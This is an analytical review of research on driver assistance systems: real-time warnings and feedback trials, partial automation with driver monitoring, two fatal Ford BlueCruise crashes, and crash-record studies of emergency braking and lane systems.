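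Warned drivers braked hard on 13.5% of passes and unwarned drivers on 14.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. But among warned drivers, hard braking became less likely the more often they had seen the warning for the same place. If the researchers used natural logarithms in their model, the odds of hard braking were about 23% lower at the tenth warning than at the first, or about 17% lower in a version that also allows for speed, time, age and personality.

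Ryder and colleagues call this a learning effect, but the drivers may have become familiar with the road rather than learned from the warnings. Someone who has driven through a junction nine times has a good idea of where the queue starts and how long the lights stay red. The control group also passed hotspots repeatedly, but the researchers measured repetition only by counting warnings shown to the other group. A fairer test would check whether warned drivers improved faster than unwarned drivers over the same number of passes.

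Places drivers pass often may differ from those they pass once. Braking at 2 m/s² is less than a third as hard as an emergency stop, so much of it was probably normal driving at junctions and traffic lights.

In the most detailed version of the analysis, repeated warnings seemed to help only drivers who scored reasonably high on agreeableness, a trait associated with cooperation. Ryder and colleagues suggest that less agreeable drivers don't accept advice from a machine, or care less about harming others. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The questionnaire measured agreeableness with only two items, and this was the only one of eight interactions between warnings and age or personality to reach statistical significance.

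The researchers think that ordinary drivers would benefit more than these professionals, because they have more room to improve.

### The i-DREAMS trials

The European i-DREAMS project tested urgent alerts, feedback after the trip and game-like rewards on several kinds of drivers. Its central idea was the safety tolerance zone, which is based on how demanding the driving is compared with how well the driver can cope at that moment. The zone has three stages: normal driving, when a crash is unlikely; danger, when a crash has become more likely; and a last stage, when a crash is developing but the driver can still avoid it.

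The thresholds between stages varied with conditions such as weather, time of day and fatigue. Song, Brijs and colleagues give the ranges in *The effectiveness of real-time and post-trip interventions*. The first warning about following too closely appeared when headway fell below a limit that ranged from 1.0 to 2.2 seconds, and a flashing icon with a sound followed at 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. On a 50 km/h road, the first speeding warning came at 51.6 to 55 km/h, and the flashing one at 52.4 to 57.5 km/h.

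The standard trial lasted 18 weeks and added one kind of support at a time:

1. For four weeks, the equipment recorded driving but stayed silent.
2. For the next four, a small display gave live alerts.
3. For another four, drivers also got scores and a map of risky moments in a phone app after each trip.
4. For the last six, the app added goals, badges and a leader board.

The project's official evaluation, *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Interventions* (Brown, Talbot and colleagues, 2023), counted risky events such as speeding, following too closely and accelerating harshly. Most were fairly mild. The table gives events per 100 km.

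| Drivers | Silent | Live alerts | Feedback added | Games added | Drivers with fewer events at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 British, cars | 275 | 261 | 251 | 241 | 76% |
| 48 Belgian, cars | 181 | 186 | 188 | 177 | 65% |
| 25 German, cars | 153 | 151 | 137 | 150 | 64% |
| 56 Greek, cars | 69 | – | 70 | 63 | 63% |
| 37 Belgian, trucks | 91 | 92 | 92 | 90 | 43% |
| 21 Portuguese, buses | 295 | 334 | – | – | 33% |

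The rows aren't directly comparable, because the equipment in Germany didn't record following distance and the Greek drivers had only the app. Events fell by 13% among British drivers and also fell among Greek drivers, and both decreases were statistically significant. The overall changes among Belgian and German car drivers, and among truck and bus drivers, could be due to chance.

Brown and colleagues could not clearly explain why professional drivers benefited less. The truck drivers started with half as many events as Belgian car drivers, so they had less to improve. But a low starting rate can't explain the result for bus drivers, who had more events than any other group and whose harsh acceleration, braking and steering became more frequent once the alerts began.

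The study had no control group, so anything else that changed over the 18 weeks could have affected the results. Conditions clearly changed in Belgium, where the first group of drivers started under pandemic restrictions and traffic grew heavier as the rules eased. This group also had delays and technical problems. Only 46% of its drivers improved, compared with 86% of the second group.

The share of drivers who improved also overstates the system's benefit, because about half would do better at the end by chance even if the system had no effect. Drivers who happen to have a bad first month tend to have a better one later, with or without the system. The truck drivers fit this pattern. Those who improved went from 117 events per 100 km to 99, and those who got worse went from 71 to 84, so the two groups were much closer by the end.

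### Live alerts, feedback and games

Live alerts had their clearest effect on how drivers shared the road, which mostly meant following distance. In Belgium and Britain combined, events in this category fell from 88 to 82 per 100 km when the alerts began, and to 75 by the end.

Song and colleagues analysed 100 drivers from the same two countries using a different measure, based on the probability and severity of risky events. On their scale from 0 to 1, the combined risk from speeding and close following fell by 0.043 when live alerts started, then hardly changed. Unlike the simple count of all events, this analysis shows a benefit in Belgium as well as Britain, so conclusions about the Belgian trial depend partly on the choice of measure.

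These results don't fit well with the theory that urgent alerts make drivers careless. The i-DREAMS display flashed and beeped, yet drivers sped and tailgated less. One difference is that it warned them about those habits, whereas the carmaker's systems warned about lanes and collisions but not speeding.

Harsh acceleration, braking and steering are a better test because the display gave no live alerts about them. If drivers had felt protected and relaxed, these events should have increased in the second phase. Across Belgium, Germany and Britain, they barely changed, from 109 to 108 per 100 km. However, four weeks may be too short for compensation to develop, and the drivers knew they were being recorded.

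Feedback after the trip did little by itself. Song and colleagues found no significant further reduction in Belgium or Britain when the app began showing scores and maps. When the games began, harsh handling decreased among Belgian drivers but not significantly among British ones, whose handling had already improved with the live alerts. In Greece, where there were no live alerts, events stayed level under feedback alone and fell after the games started. Because the games always came last, we don't know how well they would have worked without the earlier support.

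Unlike plain feedback, a leader board gives drivers a reason to care about their score. *The smart backseat driver you might welcome*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, adds that drivers could earn credits to spend in the app's digital shop. However, tram drivers who discussed the app told the researchers that a leader board could make driving less safe.

Nearly all the drivers who used the app heavily improved, including 15 of the 16 heaviest users in Belgium and 13 of 14 in Britain, but they may have used it more because they already wanted to drive better. Song and colleagues also report that drivers who adhered more closely to the live alerts reduced their speeding and tailgating risk more. However, they calculated adherence from the drivers' speeding and tailgating scores, so this result is close to being true by definition.

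Using i-DREAMS made drivers more sceptical of driver assistance. On a five-point scale, average trust in the information it gives fell from 4.04 to 3.49 in Belgium, from 3.54 to 2.15 in Germany and from 3.41 to 3.07 in Britain. Misread speed limit signs probably contributed to the fall. Only 40% to 50% of drivers said they would keep using i-DREAMS if they had the choice, although most Belgian and British drivers thought it had improved their driving.

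### What happens when the feedback stops

Fleets and insurers have tried coaching and rewards for longer than carmakers have. Song and colleagues describe a study of British heavy-vehicle drivers in which in-cab cameras reduced harsh braking and speeding. Supervisor coaching was more effective against harsh braking and cornering. In another study they describe, post-trip feedback cut risky incidents among Israeli army drivers by 8%.

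Comparisons with a control group are less encouraging. In the on-road experiment that Picco and colleagues describe, only financial incentives slowed drivers down. Song and colleagues cite three studies that also support the general conclusion that feedback needs an incentive to make a significant difference.

The effect of an incentive on driving may not last once the incentive ends. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2023), a paper on insurers that record how customers drive, describes a field experiment with about 150 participants, probably the Dutch trial that based young drivers' insurance premiums on how they drove. Speeding fell modestly, then rose again when the researchers removed the financial reward. The drivers seem to have slowed down for the reward without changing their attitude to speeding.

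Insurers' records can overstate how much drivers improve, because bad drivers leave. Suppose nine customers each brake harshly once per 100 km and a tenth customer does so 11 times, so the average is two. If the tenth customer switches to another insurer to escape the higher premium, the average halves, although nobody drives any differently. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* interprets a decline in harsh braking under one type of insurance this way.

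Removing support is also the most direct way to distinguish learning from dependence. A driver who has learned to leave a larger gap should keep doing so without the alerts, while one who has come to rely on them should do worse than before. The i-DREAMS trials never removed support once it was added, and the Swiss test ended with the warnings still on. A fifth phase with the display switched off would have taken a few more weeks of recording.

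A coaching programme eventually ends, so it is worth little if its effects don't last. Alerts built into a car can continue for as long as the owner leaves them on, and drivers who depend on them may be no worse off until they borrow an older car without them. If that car has no blind spot light, a driver who has stopped looking over their shoulder will get no warning of a motorcycle alongside.

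## Support when the car also steers and brakes

The systems described so far monitor for danger while the driver controls the car. Partial automation reverses these roles. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car behind other traffic, while lane centring steers it along the middle of its lane. When both are on, the driver has to monitor them and brake or steer as soon as they get something wrong, and is still responsible for everything they miss.

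### Why watching is harder than driving

People are poor at monitoring automation. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites decades of research from several industries in which people lost concentration and grew complacent while doing it. Ordinary driving requires constant small corrections, which help keep the driver's attention on the road. On a long, smooth motorway with the automation on, the driver has almost nothing to do, and usually nothing bad happens when their attention drifts.

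A more reliable system can make drivers less attentive, which offsets some of the safety gain. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 km and its wary driver catches 99 out of 100, so one gets through every 10,000 km. A better car makes such a mistake only every 10,000 km, or about once a year for someone who uses the system for 40 km each working day. If that driver has stopped paying close attention and catches only half the mistakes, one gets through every 20,000 km. The car is 100 times more reliable, but the car and driver together are only twice as safe.

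Drivers also misunderstand what the system can do, and experience can mislead them. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E cars that the NTSB examined, adaptive cruise control set above 65 mph (105 km/h) doesn't slow the car for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have already detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this limit because, at long range, the system could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system but doesn't mention the limit. A driver whose car has slowed behind hundreds of moving vehicles could reasonably expect it to stop behind a stationary one.

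During partial automation, risk awareness therefore requires the driver to foresee what the car will do as well as what the traffic will do.

### What drivers do with the spare attention

In studies of everyday driving that the NTSB reviews, drivers were more likely to handle phones and in-car screens when using partial automation than when driving without it, and they looked away from the road for longer. One study compared two generations of the same carmaker's system. Drivers using the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption, did considerably more of these activities.

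In an IIHS survey of people with systems from three manufacturers, many owners said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed that doing so was safer than during ordinary driving. Mueller says regular users often have a false sense of security about what the technology can do.

She also cites two studies in which drivers who trusted the system too much saw a hazard developing ahead and did not intervene. Cabin cameras can detect a driver who looks away, but these drivers were watching the hazard. They probably understood the danger too, and misjudged only what the car would do. Waiting even briefly to see whether the car will brake is dangerous, because at 100 km/h it travels 28 m in a second.

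### Alerts that drivers learn to predict

Most cars with partial automation use escalating alerts to bring a driver's attention back. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot system checked for hands on the wheel by sensing whether the driver was turning it slightly, and did not use the cabin camera. If the driver didn't respond, the alerts could go through four stages:

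1. A silent message and a flashing blue light on the central screen.
2. Faster flashing and a short tone.
3. Two short tones.
4. A continuous tone, while the car slows down and locks the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

The researchers recorded 3,858 alerts on 1,233 trips, about three per trip. Over the month, drivers responded faster and let fewer alerts escalate, but they also set off more first-stage alerts and spent more time doing other things and looking away from the road. They seem to have learned how long they could do something else before the car responded in a way that bothered them.

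There were 16 lockouts, and they became less common over time. Mueller and colleagues take the results as evidence that strict safeguards can shape behaviour, because drivers adapt to whatever the car requires. That is plausible, but this car required only a nudge of the steering wheel, which a driver can give without looking up. The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and no comparison group without alerts.

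### Two fatal crashes

Cameras that track the driver's gaze avoid that weakness but have others, as two crashes in early 2024 showed. In both, the driver of a Ford Mach-E was using the BlueCruise partial automation system in a mode that allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways. Each car hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered beforehand.

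The first driver was travelling at 120 km/h through San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before he hit the stationary car, killing its driver, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road for only 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

Ford's software gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and looking at the road for 0.2 seconds restarted the count. It therefore classified the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP's test for repeated short glances is meant to catch this pattern.

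At 120 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 130 m to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.9 seconds at that speed. To avoid the crash by braking, the driver had to notice the stationary car in about the first of those last five seconds. He could also have changed lanes, as the driver in front of him had just done.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The Ford driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The cabin camera's software recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. But a still image showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held at the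 top of the wheel. The software consistently classed this as looking at the road.

Automatic emergency braking didn't help in either crash. Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect current camera and radar systems to recognise a stationary vehicle confidently enough to brake in such conditions. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up a driver's short glances away from the road, detect whether the driver is looking at a phone or the road, and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active. Drivers can currently switch it off. The NTSB also asked for tighter speed control, because Ford's cruise control lets drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above the limit even when it is set to follow speed limits.

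Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. Ford's statement is compatible with most of the criticism, which concerns the system's design rather than whether it broke down.

Two crashes are too few to show how often partial automation leads to harm, and a drunk driver might have crashed in any car. But the investigation showed how little anyone normally learns about such crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

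### Crash rates with and without partial automation

The best comparisons cover older BMW and Nissan models. IIHS (2024) summarises two sets of results. For the first, its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, analysed insurance claims. Among Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, those with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, made no further difference.

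BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 had 13% fewer such claims with collision warning and emergency braking, and 25% fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation again brought no significant further reduction. The gain from adaptive cruise control is also doubtful, because BMWs with that feature had a better version of emergency braking too.

Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of how partial automation affects safety, because many come from minor collisions in slow traffic, where drivers seldom use it. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 American states and concentrated on motorways and similar roads. She counted only crashes that the systems might plausibly prevent, such as hitting the vehicle ahead or drifting out of the lane.

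| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Crashes into the vehicle ahead, compared with no crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

On these figures, cars with ProPILOT would have about a quarter fewer crashes than cars with only warning and emergency braking (38 for every 51). Rogues with ProPILOT and lane departure prevention had 44% fewer lane departure crashes than cars without those features, but lane departure prevention alone had no significant effect.

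Cicchino found that the benefit was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, even though drivers rarely use ProPILOT on such roads and below 37 mph it can steer only when following another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners was therefore probably responsible. Headlights are one possible explanation, since Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. For BMWs, she could examine only lane departure crashes, and partial automation had no significant effect on them.

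A major limit of these comparisons is that the records showed which cars had the system, but not whether it was on when they crashed. If owners used it for 30% of their motorway driving and it prevented a fifth of the relevant crashes during that time, the total would fall by only about 6%. A study could easily miss a change that small in either direction. The cars are also old, and newer systems may do better or worse.

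Evidence on other makes doesn't change the overall conclusion much. Cicchino cites a study that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without the company's Super Cruise system. Another researcher adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving, and Autopilot's apparent advantage shrank. However, a study of Cadillac drivers found that they braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than during ordinary driving in similar conditions.

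Even a perfect system for motorway driving could prevent only a limited share of road deaths, because motorways are already relatively safe. According to Mueller, if automation drove every mile on American interstates without crashing, deaths on all roads would fall by at most 17% and injuries by 9%.

### Keeping the driver involved

Alerts act only after the driver's attention has lapsed. Shared steering, also called cooperative steering, is meant to prevent the lapse by giving the driver something to do. The driver can make small adjustments within the lane, such as leaving more room beside a lorry, without switching the automation off. Research cited by the NTSB found that shared steering kept drivers more engaged, although the car followed the centre of the lane less precisely.

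BlueCruise allows shared steering, but this only helps drivers who use it. The driver in San Antonio wasn't touching the wheel, and the one in Philadelphia appeared to be resting her forearms on it. Drivers have little reason to keep making small steering corrections when the system is hands-free.

IIHS has rated the safeguards in partial automation systems since 2024. The ratings cover driver monitoring, escalating alerts and what the car does if the driver never responds. Testers check how accurately the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects an object the size of a phone in their hands, and whether a weight hung on the steering wheel can defeat the monitoring. Consumer Reports, an American testing organisation, publishes its own ratings, and the NTSB notes that the two have reached different conclusions about some of the same cars. Such ratings put pressure on carmakers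 to fix weaknesses, but researchers have not yet shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

### Showing drivers what the car has missed

In a silent failure, the car makes a mistake without giving any warning, usually because it hasn't detected the danger. If a display continuously marks everything the car has detected, the driver can notice anything it has missed, such as a pedestrian with no box around them.

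*From Awareness to Intent* reports a test of this idea with 48 drivers in a simulator in Guangzhou, China. The researchers divided them among four versions of a head-up display:

- No extra information.
- Coloured boxes around the road users, signs and obstacles the car had detected.
- A green line showing where the car planned to go in the next 3 to 5 seconds.
- Both the boxes and the line.

Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Every driver experienced six silent failures, three with the hazard in plain view and three with it hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. In each failure, the box was missing, the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both. The driver had to notice this and take over by braking or steering.

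Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed (about 85%). The choice of display had no significant direct effect on whether or how early they did so. Lighting and visibility mattered far more. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first.

The researchers argue that the displays helped indirectly. Drivers who saw the boxes reported better situation awareness than those with no extra information, and drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had gone. Catching a mistake may have made them feel more aware than missing one, which could explain part of the link. The paper also describes drivers as more aware at night, although its results show lower awareness ratings at night than by day.

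Showing the boxes and the line together led to lower awareness than showing the boxes alone, perhaps because the display became cluttered. Compared with no extra information, the combination raised trust by about 21 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the line alone raised it by about 16. These increases are worrying because drivers gave the ratings right after events in which the system had failed, and a display that makes an unreliable car seem trustworthy could do harm.

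The study also counted a takeover as a success without testing whether the driver would have avoided the crash, because the simulation skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers took over about 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, that leaves 15 m, barely more than the 14 m needed to stop with hard braking. Drivers had also practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met six more, so they had little chance to become bored or complacent. A driver whose first failure comes after a year of smooth motorway trips may have stopped looking at the boxes.

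### Teaching drivers what the car can do

Many people in the industry regard misunderstanding of driver assistance as a leading danger. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a July survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty per cent named misuse or misunderstanding of these systems as the main cause of road safety problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. These are opinions, not crash data, and Brembo, the brake manufacturer that sponsored the survey, has an obvious interest in a result that ranks human error above mechanical faults.

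A 2026 experiment in Japan suggests that a short briefing does little to restrain drivers' trust in partial automation. Fifty-five drivers who had never used such a system each heard one of three explanations before a 15-minute simulated motorway drive. One gave only basic instructions, another focused on the system's capabilities, including how its cameras detect other vehicles, and the third focused on its limits and when the driver might need to take over. At the end of the drive, the vehicle ahead braked too hard for the automation to handle, and an alert prompted the driver to take control.

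| Briefing | Trust before briefing (0 to 100) | Trust after drive | Median time to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 58.5 | 68.0 | 2.7 s |
| Capabilities | 50.7 | 64.0 | 2.1 s |
| Limits | 52.3 | 71.8 | 2.8 s |

Trust rose in all three groups, even though drivers gave their last rating just after a situation in which they needed to intervene. It rose most among drivers who had heard about the car's limits, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. Drivers whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering, though the correlation was weak (0.30).

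Drivers briefed on the system's capabilities took over about 0.6 seconds sooner than those briefed on its limits, or 14 m earlier at the simulator's speed of 80 km/h. They had also spent more time looking at the car's displays, so they may have understood the takeover request more quickly. But the groups had only 15 to 20 people each, and the faster group was about seven years younger on average, which could account for some of the difference. Both briefings mentioned that bad weather could impair the sensors, so they differed more in emphasis than in content.

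The drive was in good conditions, so drivers didn't need the weather warnings. A briefing might help more if it covered specific situations that drivers are likely to meet. Drivers can learn how smoothly a car steers by using it, but it is dangerous to learn that way that at 70 mph it may not brake for a stationary vehicle.

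## What the crash records show

Most of the studies described so far measured braking, glances or opinions, because crashes are too rare to count in an experiment with a few dozen drivers. Police reports and insurance claims cover millions of cars. Researchers can use them to estimate how many crashes a feature prevents on ordinary roads by comparing cars with and without it, ideally of the same model.

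### Estimating crashes that never happened

A car may appear in few police reports because it is safe or because it is rarely driven. Police records generally don't include mileage, so researchers also count a kind of crash that the feature being studied shouldn't affect. For forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, they compare how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often other vehicles hit those cars from behind.

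Suppose cars without either feature hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and get hit from behind 1,000 times. Cars with both features hit the vehicle ahead 300 times and get hit from behind 600 times. The ratio of the first kind of crash to the second falls from 1 to 0.5, which suggests that the features prevent about half of the crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead. There are fewer cars with the features, and their owners may drive less, but this lowers both counts equally and so doesn't change the ratio.

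The largest American studies, which use this method, come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The carmakers have an interest in good results and share control of the research, but MITRE, a non-profit, does the analysis, and PARTS has published several unflattering findings.

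The usual method could overstate the benefit of automatic emergency braking, because cars that brake by themselves might stop more suddenly and get hit from behind more often. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, an overview of the programme, reports that a study using each vehicle's actual mileage found a 50% cut in rear-end crashes, compared with 48% by the usual method. Any such error is therefore probably small.

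The method corrects for mileage but not for how cautiously people drive. A driver who leaves a long gap rarely hits the car ahead but gets hit from behind about as often as anyone else. If cautious people are more likely to buy emergency braking, some of the benefit researchers attribute to the brakes comes from the buyers' careful driving.

As in the studies of partial automation, the records don't show whether a feature was on when the car crashed. If emergency braking is on in 93% of equipped cars, as in the IIHS dealership survey, a 49% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 53% when it is on. The difference could be much larger for lane warnings, which more drivers switch off.

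Finally, carmakers tend to introduce new features together, in newer cars that also crash less for other reasons. By 2020, so few new cars lacked emergency braking that PARTS had to estimate the effect of those other reasons and subtract it from its results.

Insurers know how many cars they cover and for how long, and they record many scrapes that nobody reports to the police. But claims usually contain less detail than police reports about how the crash happened, so researchers often have to count every claim, including those that the assistance feature being studied could never have prevented.

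### Warning compared with braking

A 2017 study by Cicchino, summarised by Mueller, found that cars with only forward collision warning had 27% fewer rear-end crashes than cars without it. Cars that also had automatic braking had about half as many as cars with neither system. Aukema, Berman and colleagues made the same comparison for PARTS in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, using data on 2.4 million vehicles that had been in crashes. They found a smaller benefit than Cicchino did from warnings alone (16%, with a confidence interval of 13% to 20%), but almost the same benefit from warnings and braking together.

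The table gives the number of crashes left for every 100 that similar cars with neither feature would have.

| Study and type of crash | Warning only | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, all rear-end crashes | 73 | 50 |
| PARTS, all rear-end crashes | 84 | 51 |
| PARTS, rear-end crashes with injuries | 81 | 47 |

In Cicchino's study, warnings alone prevented a little over half as many crashes as warnings combined with automatic braking, but in the PARTS study they prevented only about a third as many. The PARTS estimate probably applies better to cars in general, because it covers more makes and has a narrow confidence interval.

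Cars with automatic braking also warn the driver, and their warnings may be better than those in cars that can only warn. Drivers who were already responding to the alert might also have avoided some of the crashes that the brakes prevented. For these reasons, we can't conclude that braking prevents exactly the remaining crashes.

Better data on this question may never become available, because so few newer models have a warning without automatic braking. PARTS left warning-only cars out of its later injury study for that reason.

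### A warning needs someone to act on it

In the first section's example, a driver at 50 km/h needs about 35 m to stop, so a warning about a stationary vehicle has to come at least 2.5 seconds before the collision. A car that brakes equally hard by itself can wait until about 1 second before. Many apparent dangers pass in those extra 1.5 seconds, so needless braking is easier to avoid than needless warnings.

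A driver who doesn't respond to a warning gets no benefit from it. Mueller points out that many drivers in lane departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated. Others may hear the alert but not understand it, or respond in the wrong way. Automatic braking still works for these drivers, although most systems that intervene need the driver to take over again soon afterwards.

Braking can also help when it comes too late to prevent a crash. In a 2013 demonstration that Mueller describes, IIHS drove a Mercedes into the back of a stationary car at 25 mph (40 km/h), then repeated the test at 12 mph (19 km/h) to reflect how much the Mercedes's automatic braking had slowed it in track tests. Damage fell from about $28,000 to $5,700. At the lower speed, the car had less than a quarter of the kinetic energy. A driver who responds late to a warning can get the same kind of benefit, but only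 by braking before impact.

### Injuries in rear-end crashes

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers cars from the 2015 to 2023 model years and police reports from 16 states. Every car with automatic braking also had forward collision warning, so these figures show the combined effect of the two systems.

| Worst injury to anyone involved | Reduction in rear-end crashes | 95% confidence interval |
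|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The benefit may be larger in the second row because braking turns some injury crashes into crashes without injuries. In nearly 90% of the crashes in that row, police recorded only minor injuries. PARTS suggests that the benefit is smaller for serious and fatal crashes because they more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle.

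The systems seem to be improving. The reduction in all rear-end crashes was 45.5% for 2015–2017 cars and 51.6% for 2021–2023 cars. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, it rose from 49.1% to 58.5%, although the report is inconsistent about whether this second increase is statistically significant. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) describes a similar result from a study that the University of Michigan produced with General Motors. Among the company's 2020–2024 cars, those with emergency braking had 57% fewer injury crashes of the relevant type.

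Pedestrians benefit much less. PARTS found that cars with pedestrian braking had 8.5% fewer frontal crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles (interval 3.6% to 13.2%). Mueller cites an IIHS study that found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. The reason for the gap is unclear, but the PARTS figure is an average across nine carmakers' systems, including some early ones. Mueller notes that these systems can work poorly in the dark.

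### Older drivers and icy roads

Emergency braking also helps some drivers more than others. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) gives these reductions in rear-end crashes from the partnership's 2025 work:

| Driver's age | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | 52.3% |
| 25 to 64 | 49.7% |
| 65 to 74 | 42.4% |
| 75 and over | 35.3% |

The brakes work the same way whoever is driving, so part of the benefit may depend on how quickly the driver responds to the warning. Alternatively, younger drivers may have more of the crashes these systems prevent best, such as running into slowing traffic while looking at a phone. The records don't show which explanation is right.

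The 2026 report also examined conditions in which the systems may work less well. Cars with emergency braking made up a larger share of rear-end crashes on ice, snow and curves than would be expected if the system helped equally everywhere, after allowing for how common those cars are in each place. On ice, a car can detect the danger in time but lack the grip to stop. On a curve, the sensors may not point at the vehicle ahead until late.

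PARTS acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than a direct estimate of crashes prevented. A larger share of crashes could also reflect who drives newer cars in winter, or how they drive them. Drivers still have a reason not to rely on emergency braking on slippery roads.

### Blind spots and lane departures

Blind spot detection is closer to pure decision support, because in most cars it only alerts the driver. Mueller reports that it reduces lane-change crashes by 14%. Insurance claims for injuries and for damage to other vehicles are also lower. It has an advantage over many other warnings because it informs an awake driver who is about to act on the information.

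The evidence on lane departure warning is less consistent. Mueller says it has reduced police-reported crashes in which a car leaves the road, sideswipes another vehicle or hits one head-on, but not insurance claims. She cites PARTS as one of the studies of police data, but PARTS found a significant benefit only when the car could also steer itself back into its lane. The table gives the reduction in single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road.

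| Equipment | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (not significant) | 5% (not significant) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Aukema and colleagues also found no significant benefit from the warning alone. The disagreement is therefore partly between police-data studies, and warnings on their own probably have a small effect at best.

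Claims data are also poorly suited to detecting such an effect. Most claims come from low-speed incidents in car parks, which lane warnings don't prevent. Suppose lane drifting causes 3 out of every 100 claims and a warning prevents a tenth of those. Total claims then fall by only 0.3%, which would be very hard to detect. A researcher with police reports can look at just the crashes in which a car drifted, and would see a 10% reduction.

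The type of insurance also affects which crashes appear in claims data. Researchers often examine property damage liability claims, which cover damage to other people's property. If a driver falls asleep and rolls into a ditch, the damage may be only to the driver's own car, in which case the crash won't appear in those claims.

Lane systems may reduce deaths more than they reduce ordinary insurance claims. A separate NHTSA study of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 estimated that models with lane keeping assistance were 24% less likely to be in fatal crashes in which a car left the road. The interval runs from 2% to 42%, so the true benefit could be very small or very large. Because the study looked at systems that steer the car themselves, it can't show that a warning would have saved the same people.

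### What Mazda's claims add

The Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for Mazdas from the 2015 to 2023 model years with several bundles of driver assistance features. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) summarises the results.

| Features | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with collision warning | 13% fewer | 9% fewer |
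| Largest bundle | 39% fewer | 21% fewer (not significant) |
| Blind spot detection with rear cross-traffic alert | Nearly 10% fewer | 13% fewer |

The 13% figure is compatible with the much larger reductions in police data. If a quarter of property damage claims came from running into the vehicle ahead, and the system prevented half of those crashes, total claims would fall by 12.5%.

The largest bundle added pedestrian detection, adaptive cruise control, automatic high beams, lane warning and prevention, automatic braking in reverse, and an alert for tired or distracted drivers. The biggest additional reductions came with pedestrian detection and reverse braking. The larger bundles were also on newer cars with improved versions of the older features, so having more features doesn't fully explain the difference between 13% and 39%. Most of that difference probably doesn't come from warnings,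 since reverse braking acts by itself and prevents many car-park collisions.

Adding the driver attention alert brought no further reduction in claims. IIHS suggests that the alert may be active too rarely, because it starts working only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph (66 to 138 km/h) and may not work without clear lane markings. Few of the low-speed crashes that dominate claims happen under those conditions. This is reason to doubt that the alert prevents many ordinary collisions, but it doesn't rule out a benefit on long motorway trips or from systems that monitor the driver's eyes.

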